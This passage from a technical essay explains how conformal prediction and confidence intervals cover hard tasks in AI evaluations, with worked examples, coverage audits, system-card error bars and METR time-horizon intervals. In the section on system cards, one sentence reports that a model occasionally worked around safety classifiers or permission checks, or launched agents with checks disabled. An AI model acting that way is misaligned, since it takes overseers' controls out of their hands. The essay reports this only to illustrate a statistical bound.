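Their main method fits one quantile regression to the calibration data, without the new task, and uses it for all new tasks. It can therefore cover too little as well as too much. For m groups, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, coverage in every group G differs from 1 − α by at most

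(1/P(G)) × (C√(m/n) + m/n + max(α, 1 − α) × √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)),

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The theorem assumes continuous errors, if necessary after adding random noise to break ties.

This bound is useful only with far more data than most AI evaluations have. For a group with a tenth of the tasks, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 27 percentage points with 10,000 calibration tasks and 8 with 100,000. Actual coverage can be much closer to the target than the bound guarantees.

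The main error term in the Kandinsky bound shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration tasks, so using four times as many tasks halves it. The same increase cuts the largest possible excess coverage in the method of Gibbs and colleagues to about a quarter. However, that excess is an average over calibration sets, whereas the Kandinsky bound applies to most individual calibration sets. Bairaktari and colleagues also describe a version that includes the new task and has an average error of order m/n. It needs at least one regression for each new task, and a simple implementation needs one for each possible outcome.

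The main method was tested on detecting toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by demographic attributes and by whether the comment was toxic. With an average of more than 500 calibration comments per group, it had the smallest average deviation from the target coverage. With 250 per group, calibrating toxic and non-toxic comments separately worked better. An evaluator with a few hundred tasks gains little from running fewer regressions, so the method of Gibbs and colleagues is the better choice when features alone define the groups.

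### Which groups an evaluator can choose

The evaluator must be able to tell which group a new task belongs to before the model attempts it. Tasks can be grouped by human completion time if someone has timed or estimated them in advance. They can also be grouped by programming language, number of files or the share of earlier models that failed them. They can't be grouped by whether the model being evaluated failed them, because the evaluator learns this only after the run, too late to use it to choose a margin.

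Separate margins help only if the errors differ between groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that when the errors have similar distributions in every group, the ordinary method may give nearly equal coverage. Grouping tasks by how long they take humans may not separate the errors well. For pass-or-fail tasks, scores are hardest to predict when the model succeeds about half the time, so a group of long tasks could mix unpredictable tasks with ones the model almost always fails. An evaluator could instead group tasks by predicted score, for example below 20, from 20 to 80, and above 80.

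Vovk's version of the guarantee allows such groups to depend on the data used to fit the predictor. Boström and Johansson (2020), in *Mondrian conformal regressors*, proposed using groups instead of scaling each interval by an estimate of difficulty. Such scaling causes problems when the estimate contains little information about the true error.

### Groups picked after seeing the misses

Suppose the errors on 100 calibration tasks are unrelated to the tasks' features. An evaluator inspects the ten largest errors, finds an unusual combination of features that only those ten tasks share, and puts them in a separate group. For the other 90 tasks, the 90% margin is the 82nd smallest error. If almost no new task has that combination, nearly all new tasks get this margin, and coverage is about 82/101, or 81%.

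This does the same harm as discarding the ten tasks. Moving the boundary between "short" and "long" to isolate a few bad misses has the same effect on a smaller scale. Splitting the calibration data further restores the guarantee, as it does when choosing a predictor.

Gibbs and colleagues are more relaxed about adjusting the margins after finding low coverage somewhere. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't strictly apply afterwards, but expect small changes to be acceptable if the evaluator doesn't adjust the margins so often that they fit the observed misses. This is reasonable for exploring data, but an evaluator who reports a guarantee should recalibrate on fresh tasks.

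Some methods use the data to find groups. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (Zhang and Candès, 2024) looks for clusters in the data and keeps the marginal guarantee, but coverage within the clusters is only approximate. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims for 90% coverage among new cases selected by a fixed rule that uses the data, such as "take the ten tasks with the highest predicted scores". The evaluator must specify the rule but need not know in advance which tasks it will pick.

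### Groups defined by the outcome

Label-conditional conformal prediction can guarantee coverage among the tasks a model turns out to fail, even though the evaluator doesn't know in advance which tasks those are. The evaluator decides whether to include "fail" in a new task's prediction set by comparing the task with calibration tasks the model failed, and whether to include "pass" by comparing it with calibration tasks the model passed. At α = 0.1, the set includes "fail" for at least 90% of the tasks the model fails and "pass" for at least 90% of the tasks it passes.

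In Vovk's spam experiment, with an allowed miss rate of 5%, the ordinary method missed the correct label for 3.64% of legitimate emails and 9.06% of spam on average. Calibrating the two labels separately changed these rates to 5.10% and 5.15%.

An evaluator can't tell from this guarantee how often a prediction of "fail" is wrong. Suppose a model passes 950 of 1,000 tasks, no prediction set is empty, and the sets miss the true outcome for exactly 10% of the passed tasks and 10% of the failed ones. Then 95 of the passed tasks have a set containing only "fail", as do at most 45 of the failed tasks. A prediction of "fail" alone is therefore wrong in at least 95 of 140 cases, or about 68% of the time.

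Vovk also points out that the allowed miss rate can differ between groups. In a test for a dangerous capability, an evaluator might allow a 1% chance of leaving "pass" out of the prediction set when the model would pass, and a 10% chance of leaving out "fail" when it would fail. With fewer than 99 calibration tasks that the model passed, the 1% limit forces every prediction set to include "pass".

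### Variation within a group

Coverage of 90% on hard tasks is still an average over those tasks. If a quarter of them are especially hard to predict, the α/p bound allows a miss rate of up to 0.1/0.25, or 40%, on that quarter.

Naming the hard tasks as a group still gives this quarter of them some protection. If hard tasks are a fifth of the suite, a quarter of them is only 5% of all tasks, so pooled 90% intervals could miss every one. When a subgroup lies entirely inside a named group, the bound depends on its share of that group rather than of all tasks. A subgroup spread over several named groups may gain nothing.

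The evaluator could divide the hard tasks further, but four equal groups would need four times as many hard calibration tasks to keep coverage as stable in each. The same objection would apply to the smaller groups, and the impossibility theorem rules out continuing until every task has its own guarantee. A practical place to stop is at the groups for which someone will make separate decisions. If an organisation will use a model either for all long tasks or for none, average coverage over long tasks is relevant. If it might use the model only for long security tasks, it needs enough calibration tasks of that kind to make them a separate group.

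## Do intervals that widen with estimated difficulty cover hard tasks?

Each group needs its own calibration tasks, so an evaluator with a few hundred tasks can set margins for only a few groups. The alternative is to vary each interval's width with the task's estimated difficulty and calibrate all the intervals together. Average coverage then stays at 90% however bad the estimates are, but coverage on hard tasks depends on how well the estimates identify them.

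### Dividing errors by a predicted error size

The evaluator fits the predictor f as before, and then fits a second model, s, that predicts the size of f's error from the task's features. The nonconformity score of a calibration task is

S = |Y − f(X)| / s(X).

Dividing each error by s(X), the error the evaluator expected on that task, turns an 18-point error into 1.8 where the expected error was 10 and 0.45 where it was 40. The cutoff q is the k-th smallest of these scaled errors, with the same k as before. The interval for a new task runs from f(X) − q × s(X) to f(X) + q × s(X).

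The rank argument still applies because the evaluator fixed both f and s before using the calibration set. It holds for any positive s, even one that estimates difficulty poorly.

In the earlier example, errors on easy tasks (80% of the suite) are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, and errors on hard tasks between 0 and 40. Dividing these errors by scales of 10 and 40 spreads both groups evenly between 0 and 1. The cutoff is then 0.9, which gives margins of 9 and 36 points and 90% coverage in both groups. Calibrating each group separately would give the same margins, but scaling uses all the calibration tasks to set both. With 100 calibration tasks, the standard deviation of coverage on hard tasks is 3 percentage points, compared with about 6 when calibrating on only the 20 hard ones.

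The scales only have to be right relative to each other. Doubling them to 20 and 80 would halve the cutoff to 0.45 and leave the margins unchanged. More generally, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023) prove in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* that, for independent data, coverage is the same in every group if the scaled errors have the same distribution in each. This condition holds when each outcome is a typical value plus noise, the noise has the same shape everywhere, and s is proportional to the noise's spread.

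In simulated data where the noise grows with the typical value, fixed-width 90% intervals covered 95.1% of the third of cases with the least noise and 85.6% of the third with the most. Intervals scaled by the true noise level covered between 89.8% and 90.5% of the cases in each third.

Pass-or-fail tasks violate the condition about shape. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each task in a first group, which makes up 60% of the tasks, and a 20% chance of passing each of the rest. The evaluator correctly predicts mean scores of 50 and 20 points and divides each error by the true standard deviation, which is 50 points in the first group and 40 in the second. Every scaled error in the first group is 1. In the second group it is 0.5 after a failure and 2 after a pass. With plenty of calibration data the cutoff is 1, so the interval is 0 to 100 for the first group and 0 to 60 for the second,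 and the second interval misses every pass. Coverage is 100% in the first group and 80% in the second, even though the evaluator used the true means and standard deviations.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate s, usually from errors on the fitting set. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that these errors are misleadingly small. A large neural network can bring them close to zero, and then they are little help in predicting which new tasks will be hard. Calibration would correct the scales if they were all too small by the same factor. But if the evaluator's scales were 10 for easy tasks and only 20 for hard ones, the cutoff would be 1 and coverage on hard tasks would be 50%, no better than with a single margin. The evaluator can avoid this bias by estimating s on tasks not used to fit f or to calibrate, but that leaves fewer tasks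 for those two steps.

Practitioners often add a constant to s so that a few tiny predicted errors do not dominate the calibration. Romano and colleagues did this in their experiments and found that it helped considerably. But adding a constant also reduces the ratio between the scales. In the example, adding 10 points to both scales turns 10 and 40 into 20 and 50, and coverage on hard tasks drops from 90% to 61%.

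### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues propose estimating the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, the evaluator fits one model, l(X), to the 5th percentile of the scores that tasks with features X receive, and another, u(X), to the 95th. If both were exactly right, the range from l(X) to u(X) would cover 90% of outcomes on every task. Since they rarely are, the method corrects them with the calibration set, using the nonconformity score

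E = max(l(X) − Y, Y − u(X)).

If the estimated range is 50 to 80 and the model scores 45, E is 5 because the score is 5 points outside the range. If the model scores 62, E is −12 because the score is 12 points inside the nearer end. The evaluator takes the k-th smallest E as q and reports the interval from l(X) − q to u(X) + q. A negative q narrows the range. The rank argument again guarantees average coverage of at least 90%, even if the two models estimate the range poorly.

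On 11 standard data sets, Romano and colleagues compared three kinds of intervals built with neural networks. All had average coverage close to 90%. In units of the average size of the outcome, the average length was 2.16 for fixed-width intervals, 1.81 for scaled errors and 1.40 for conformalized quantile regression. Without the calibration step, the estimated ranges covered 88.5% of outcomes. These averages over all cases show that conformalized quantile regression gave the shortest intervals, but not how well those intervals covered the hard cases.

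*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) gives conditions under which the hard cases are covered too. If the data points are independent and the estimated percentiles approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, then coverage approaches 90% on all but a share of cases that shrinks to zero. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the evaluator assumes the percentiles can be learned.

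The correction adds the same number of points to every interval, which matters when data are limited. Suppose errors in the example are equally likely in both directions, and the right ranges extend 9 points on each side of the prediction for easy tasks and 36 for hard ones. If the estimated ranges are half as wide, at 4.5 and 18 points, the correction adds 5.3 points to each side of every interval. Coverage is then 98% on easy tasks and 58% on hard ones. Scaled errors would have fixed this mistake completely, because both ranges are too narrow by the same factor. Dewolf and colleagues observed the same difference in their simulations.

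Sesia and Candès describe a variant that divides E by the width of the estimated range, so that wide ranges get a larger correction. It would restore 90% coverage in both groups here. But on all 12 of their real data sets, the original version had the narrowest intervals on average, with similar average coverage.

Conformalized quantile regression is of little use for a single pass-or-fail run. Whenever the chance of passing is between 5% and 95%, the true 5th percentile is 0 and the true 95th is 100, so even perfect quantile estimates give an interval from 0 to 100.

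### Hard tasks mistaken for easy ones

Now suppose that the evaluator uses scaled errors with the right scales, 10 and 40, but mistakes half of the hard tasks for easy ones. These might be tasks with a short description and a faulty grader, for example. They make up 10% of the suite, and their scaled errors are spread between 0 and 4 instead of between 0 and 1. For the other 90% of tasks the scale is correct. If c is the cutoff, overall coverage is

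0.9 × c + 0.1 × c/4,

and setting this equal to 0.9 gives c ≈ 0.973.

| Tasks | Share | Scale used | Margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 10 | 9.7 | 97% |
| Hard, recognised as hard | 10% | 40 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Hard, mistaken for easy | 10% | 10 | 9.7 | 24% |
| All | 100% | – | 12.6 on average | 90% |

The overlooked hard tasks make up a tenth of the suite but account for about three-quarters of the misses. The intervals for the other tasks are slightly too wide, which keeps average coverage at 90%. Coverage across all hard tasks is 61%, up from 50% with a single margin.

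Other methods that rely on the same labels do no better. If the evaluator calibrated separately on tasks labelled easy and tasks labelled hard, the overlooked tasks would get a margin of 9.8 points. Conformalized quantile regression with the corresponding ranges would give them the same margin and 24% coverage.

Comparing average widths does not reveal the mistake either. If the evaluator had recognised every hard task, the average margin would be 14.4 points. The wrong labels give a smaller average margin with the same overall coverage, so someone choosing between the two difficulty estimates by average width would choose the worse one.

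A narrow interval therefore doesn't prove that a task is easy, though a wide one may be a sign of difficulty. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* uses scaled errors for the scores that AI judges give to summaries, where each score is computed from a checklist of yes-or-no answers. Randomly flipping a larger share of the answers (20%, 40%, then 60%) made the intervals wider, which is good evidence that the width responds to inputs unlike the training data. Coverage could still be low for summaries that are hard to score but have ordinary-looking checklists, and the reported coverage is for the test data as a whole.

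### Checking coverage by difficulty and by width

The evaluator can check whether the intervals cover hard tasks by using tasks that were not used for fitting or calibration, and comparing how often the intervals contain the actual score in each difficulty group.

Grouping by interval width is convenient because every task already has an interval width. In the example with overlooked tasks, though, coverage would be 97% among the wide intervals and 89% among the narrow ones. Both figures look fine because the narrow group has eight easy tasks for each overlooked one.

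Dewolf and colleagues call this problem contamination. In their simulation, fixed-width intervals covered 95.1% of the cases with low true noise and 85.6% of those with high true noise. When they instead grouped cases by a poor estimate of the noise, which mixed the least and most noisy cases, the same intervals appeared to cover 90.5% of the cases in each of the three groups. An audit should therefore group tasks by information that was not used to set the widths. If s depends on the length of the description and the number of files, the evaluator might group audit tasks by the time that experts needed.

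Dewolf and colleagues also note that estimating the noise well requires several measurements of cases with the same features. Most of their real data sets had no such repeats, but an AI evaluator can rerun a task. If the interval for one task misses eight of ten new runs, it is too narrow or in the wrong place for that task, whatever the task's label.

Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction Through Input Transformations*, count a photograph as hard if adding a little random noise to it changes the classifier's output a lot. They sort the photographs by the size of this change and divide them into 50 bins of equal size. Equal sizes matter because bins based on the size of the prediction set can be very uneven, and the coverage measured in a bin with only a few cases is mostly due to chance.

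Researchers tested nine image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 20,000 images for tuning and calibration and 20,000 for testing. For each method, they recorded the largest gap between any bin's coverage and the 90% target. For the method with the smallest prediction sets, this gap averaged 30 points, so coverage in its worst bin was about 60%. Calibrating the same nonconformity score separately within difficulty groups reduced the gap to 5 points.

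Some of that remaining gap is due to chance. Each bin held 400 test images, so even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every bin, the largest of 50 gaps would typically be about 4 points. The comparison also favours the separately calibrated method, because Jang and Lee formed its groups using the same kind of difficulty measure they used for the test. The 30-point gap is much too large for either of these to explain.

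### How many hard tasks an audit needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to notice if coverage on hard tasks is 80% instead of 90%. A standard design allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when coverage is really 90%, and asks for an 80% chance of an alarm when it is really 80%. The usual normal approximation gives the required number of hard audit tasks as

n ≈ ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 69.

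With 70 tasks, the evaluator would raise the alarm at 12 or more misses. By exact calculation, this happens 4.4% of the time if coverage is 90% and 77% of the time if it is 80%, so 70 tasks are slightly too few.

Larger drops in coverage take far fewer tasks to detect. Telling 85% coverage from 90% takes about 250 hard tasks. If coverage has fallen to 50%, as it did with a single margin, eight hard tasks are enough, with three or more misses triggering an alarm.

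Many evaluations would struggle to set aside even 70 hard tasks for an audit. If a fifth of the tasks are hard, the evaluator needs a pool of about 350 to find 70 hard ones, although the model only has to be run on those 70. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, this leaves 150 for fitting and calibration. With only 20 hard audit tasks, the alarm would go off at five or more misses, and the evaluator would overlook a drop to 80% coverage nearly two times in three, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the intervals cover hard tasks.

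The audit also can't show whether poor coverage comes from a bad difficulty estimate or an unlucky calibration set, because it measures only the coverage of the intervals in use.

### Searching for the worst group

An evaluator who doesn't know where the intervals might fail will want to check many groups. If 20 separate groups are each tested with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, giving each test a 0.25% false alarm rate. Each group then needs about 140 audit tasks instead of 70 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 80% coverage.

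Reporting the coverage of the worst group has the same problem. If an evaluator divides 100 audit tasks into ten groups of ten, and true coverage is 90% in every group, the worst group's measured coverage will be 70% or less about half the time.

A widely used measure, worst-slab coverage, searches much more freely for groups with low coverage. The computer picks many random weightings of the features, sorts the cases by each weighted sum, and looks for the stretch of the sorted list with the lowest coverage, considering only stretches that contain at least a chosen share of the cases. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, report it for nine data sets. On one of them, about health spending, fixed-width intervals and intervals based on scaled errors both covered 90.2% of cases overall, but in the worst slab the fixed-width intervals covered 44% and the scaled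 ones 80%.

Both figures underestimate true coverage, because Zhou and colleagues searched for the slab and measured its coverage on the same data. When they measured it on separate data, the values were often close to 90%. They prefer to use the same data for both steps because using separate data may hide local failures. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, warn that the measure exaggerates failures when test data are scarce. The comparison between 44% and 80% is still informative, since the same kind of search produced both figures, but the 80% alone doesn't establish that scaled errors failed anywhere. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about one region should find it with half of the audit tasks and measure its coverage with the other half, which needs no correction for the search.

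### Predicting the misses

A more flexible audit is to train a classifier to predict from a task's features whether the interval will cover the outcome. If coverage is 90% on every task, the features contain no information about the misses, so no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage.

Braun and colleagues use this to measure how far coverage is from the target. In the single-margin example, coverage is 100% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Each forecast is scored by its squared error, with a hit counted as 1 and a miss as 0. Always forecasting 0.9 gives an average squared error of 0.09. A classifier that recognises the groups forecasts 1 for easy tasks and 0.5 for hard ones, which gives an average of 0.05. The difference, 0.04, is the average squared distance between a task's coverage and the target, so the typical distance is √0.04,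 or 20 percentage points.

A weaker classifier would give a smaller difference. Apart from sampling error, the result is therefore a lower bound on how uneven coverage is, and a difference of zero may only mean the classifier was poor. Braun and colleagues use cross-validation to test the classifier only on cases it was not trained on. Otherwise it could memorise the misses, creating the appearance of a coverage failure that isn't there.

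Zhou and colleagues use a similar classifier to estimate coverage for each case, then average the distance between these estimates and 90%. They report shortfalls and excesses separately. In the single-margin example, each would contribute 8 points to an average distance of 16. Random errors in the estimates also count as distance, so the average can be above zero even when coverage is the same for every case.

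Zhou and colleagues tested the index on four kinds of simulated data, where they could calculate true coverage. The index ranked nine interval methods in nearly the right order when they used 1,000 cases to build the intervals and another 1,000 to train the classifier. The rank correlation, which gave more weight to pairs of methods that differed a lot, was between 0.78 and 0.90. A simple linear classifier did badly on the data with a complicated structure. They recommend training the classifier on at least 400 cases, which is more than most AI evaluations could spare.

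On hourly bicycle rental data, the method identified where coverage failed. Fixed-width intervals had good average coverage, but they covered less than 60% of outcomes during rush hours on warm days and more than intended at night. Scaling the errors reduced these shortfalls but did not remove them. Conformalized quantile regression came closest to even coverage.

Every audit of this kind depends on the recorded features. If none of them distinguishes the overlooked hard tasks from easy ones, a classifier will predict 89% coverage for both. Three-quarters of the misses would still be overlooked hard tasks, so the evaluator could read the misses by hand and look for a feature worth recording. Any margins based on that feature would need fresh calibration tasks.

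### Grouping by the outcome

Some audits group cases by a quantity that is known only once the correct answer is known. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) built sets of candidates for the next word or word fragment and divided 2,000 test cases by the probability the language model had assigned to the correct answer. Coverage was 91.3% when this probability was high, 89.4% when it was medium and 88.1% when it was low. They concluded that the method does not systematically fail for particular types of input.

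The grouping can't support that conclusion, because it depends on the probability of the correct answer, which nobody knows before knowing the answer. Each group also mixes different types of input, so one type could have low coverage in all three groups.

Checking coverage among the tasks a model failed can make good prediction sets look faulty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each task, and every prediction set contains only "pass". Coverage is 95% on each task but 0% among the tasks the model fails. To check coverage on hard tasks, the evaluator needs to group tasks using information available before the run.

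## What does the interval printed beside a capability or safety score cover?

Most intervals published beside AI scores are confidence intervals for a mean score, a success rate or a parameter of a fitted curve. They carry no conformal guarantee about the next task, although a few AI studies do report conformal intervals. A 95% confidence interval for an average can be correct even when that average is far from the model's success rate on both easy and hard tasks.

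### One result, several quantities

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once each and passes 140. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, 70% is an estimate of the model's mean pass rate over that population. The usual 95% interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/200),

or 70% plus or minus 6.4 points. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores has a nearly normal distribution.

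Hoeffding's inequality avoids this approximation. For n independent scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the observed average m satisfies

P(|m − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

at every sample size. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40/400), so the interval is 70% plus or minus 9.6 points. It is distribution-free, as conformal intervals are, but the quantity it covers is still the mean.

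The evaluator can use a conformal set to predict the next outcome. If no features distinguish one task from another, the rule predicts "pass" every time, and each failure counts as an error of 1. The model failed 60 of the 200 tasks, so the p-value for "fail" is (60 + 1)/201, or 30%. This is above 10%, so a 90% set has to include "fail". The set is then "pass or fail", which is uninformative because it covers every possible outcome. It would contain only "pass" if the model had failed at most 19 of the 200 tasks.

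Of the 200 tasks, 160 are easy and 40 are hard, where "hard" means that the model is likely to fail. Outcomes in the two groups are about equally predictable. The model passed 132 of the easy tasks (82.5%) and 8 of the hard ones (20%), and the overall interval contains neither rate.

| Quantity | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate, all tasks | 95% normal approximation | 63.6% to 76.4% |
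| Mean pass rate, all tasks | 95% Hoeffding interval | 60.4% to 79.6% |
| Outcome on the next task | 90% conformal set | pass or fail |
| Mean pass rate, easy tasks | 95% normal approximation | 76.6% to 88.4% |
| Mean pass rate, hard tasks | 95% normal approximation | 7.6% to 32.4% |

Separate conformal sets for easy and hard tasks would not help at the 90% level, because both sets would still contain both outcomes. The p-value for "fail" among easy tasks is 29/161, or 18%, and the p-value for "pass" among hard tasks is 9/41, or 22%. Both are above the 10% cutoff for excluding an outcome. For pass-or-fail tasks, the group pass rates are more useful than the sets.

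The width of a confidence interval also depends on whether the evaluator wants to know about these 200 tasks or about others like them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from an unseen "super-population". If x is the model's expected score on a question and σ² is the variance between repeated answers to that question, the variance of the average score is

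(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

for n questions with K answers each. The first term is there because another sample would contain different questions. It disappears if the evaluator only wants the model's average on the questions already in the benchmark.

In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. With 200 questions and five answers to each, the 95% interval is plus or minus 2.5 points for these questions and 4.7 points for the super-population. More answers per question would shrink the interval for these questions towards zero, but the interval for the super-population cannot go below plus or minus 4.0 points without more questions.

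### When the usual formulas hold

The normal approximation needs many independent tasks and a pass rate that isn't close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated evaluations with true pass rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. With 100 tasks, nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time.

That 92.5% is an average over pass rates. A model that passes 98% of tasks has a 13% chance of passing all 100 in an evaluation. When it does, the formula gives an interval of 100% plus or minus 0, which misses the true rate, so coverage falls to about 87%. Evaluations of very capable models, or of rare failures, often involve rates this close to 0% or 100%.

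Two other intervals work better for pass-or-fail results. The exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains every pass rate for which the observed result would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. Its coverage is at least 95% for every pass rate and every number of tasks, if the tasks are drawn independently and the model attempts each once. The Wilson interval is approximate and usually narrower. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary, so they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform distribution over pass rates.

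The choice of interval hardly matters for 140 passes in 200 tasks, since the Wilson and exact intervals both run from about 63% to 76%. For the 8 passes in 40 hard tasks, the Wilson interval is 10.5% to 34.8%, noticeably higher than the normal one. For 20 passes in 20 tasks, the normal interval has zero width, while the exact one runs from 83% to 100%.

The bootstrap replaces a formula with resampling. The evaluator draws 200 results with replacement from the 200 observed, recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful when the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. It doesn't make up for a small sample. If a model passes all 20 of 20 tasks, every resample also has 20 passes, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues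 found that bootstrap intervals also contain the true score less often than stated when there are few tasks.

All of these methods give inaccurate intervals if the evaluator treats related tasks as independent. Even Hoeffding's interval, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, assumes independence. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how much scores within a cluster of related tasks vary together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

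Suppose the 200 tasks came from 20 code repositories, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same repository. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval widens from plus or minus 6.4 points to 10.6. Doubling the tasks from each repository would narrow it only to 9.8, while doubling the number of repositories would narrow it to 7.5. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this point to planning an evaluation's precision from earlier results.

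Clustered standard errors also need many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals had too little coverage in small samples, with or without the cluster correction, and only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. The comparison favours that model because the researchers generated the data from its own assumptions. When they changed the distribution of pass rates, the model's coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal intervals.

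### Error bars in system cards

When AI developers release a model, they publish a system card that reports on the model's capabilities and risks. The scores in system cards are usually averages over tasks, repeated attempts or both.

*Section 6*, part of an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a mean score of 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model made five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If we treat the score as a pass rate and all 445 attempts as independent, the 95% interval is plus or minus 3.6 points. If the five attempts at a task always had the same result, there would in effect be only 89 data points, and the interval would be plus or minus 8.0 points.

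The right figure for new tasks of the same kind lies between these two, and evidence suggests it is often closer to the wider one. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs by 26 AI systems on METR's tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length.

The same summary reports that separate trials on a multimodal version of SWE-bench scored between 56.4% and 61.4%. This range reflects how much the score changes when the model repeats the same tasks. It doesn't include the variation from choosing different tasks.

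A fitted capability score is less directly tied to the outcome of any single task. According to *Section 2* of the summary, Anthropic used item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score, and Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend but with large error bars. The interval covers the ability parameter θ. An evaluator also needs a task's difficulty to convert θ into a chance of passing that task. Most benchmarks in the fit were too easy to provide much information about a model at this level, which is one reason to expect a wide interval.

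Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had a slightly lower net accuracy than the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without access to sources, but "within error bars". Net accuracy is an average over questions, so the two models could still differ considerably on one type of question.

Separate error bars are also a poor way to compare two models that answered the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the interval for the average difference. Variation in difficulty that affects both models then partly cancels out. If two models each have an interval of plus or minus 6.4 points, the interval for their difference is plus or minus 9.0 if we ignore the pairing, but 6.4 if we use it and their question scores have a correlation of 0.5. An 8-point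 difference would then be statistically significant only in the paired analysis.

Some safety figures are rates with no interval. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. The α/p bound applies to this rate as it does to missed intervals. If one kind of work makes up 0.1% of completions, an overall rate of 0.01% allows a rate of up to 10% within it. The figure also counts only what the monitoring detected.

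### METR's time-horizon intervals

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half of the time. Its interval covers a fitted parameter. METR (2026) explains the calculation in a note on its modelling assumptions. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits the curve

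P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The spread of the refitted values of h gives the 95% interval. Because whole families enter or leave the sample together, this method accounts for the similarity between tasks in a family and between attempts at one task.

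The intervals around time horizons are wide. METR's (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons gives 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to how few tasks in the suite the best models still failed.

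Nguyen and Fithian say such an interval should cover the time horizon, which they define as the task length at which a model's average success rate is 50%. The average is over all tasks of that length in the distribution from which tasks are randomly drawn.

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in how often a model succeeds at them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours and failed every time on another third. So 50% is not the model's chance of success on most tasks near the horizon, and a more precise estimate of the horizon would not change this.

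The definition also depends on the distribution of tasks, so horizons measured on different mixes of tasks estimate different quantities. METR (2026) wrote that enlarging its suite had highlighted the importance of defining that distribution. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

The bootstrap accounts for which tasks happened to be in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. It does not account for the choice of curve. When METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, though the lower estimates were generally within the published intervals.

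The choice of curve can matter more for weaker models, whose intervals are narrower. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. A bootstrap that refits the same type of curve every time doesn't account for error from using the wrong shape.

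METR also treats the human completion times as exact when it computes its intervals, though it estimates that only 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes this uncertainty and finds that the intervals widen by only 14%, because errors that vary from task to task largely average out. But ErnestScribbler calculates that an error shared by all tasks, if it were as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

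### No failures in 300 prompts

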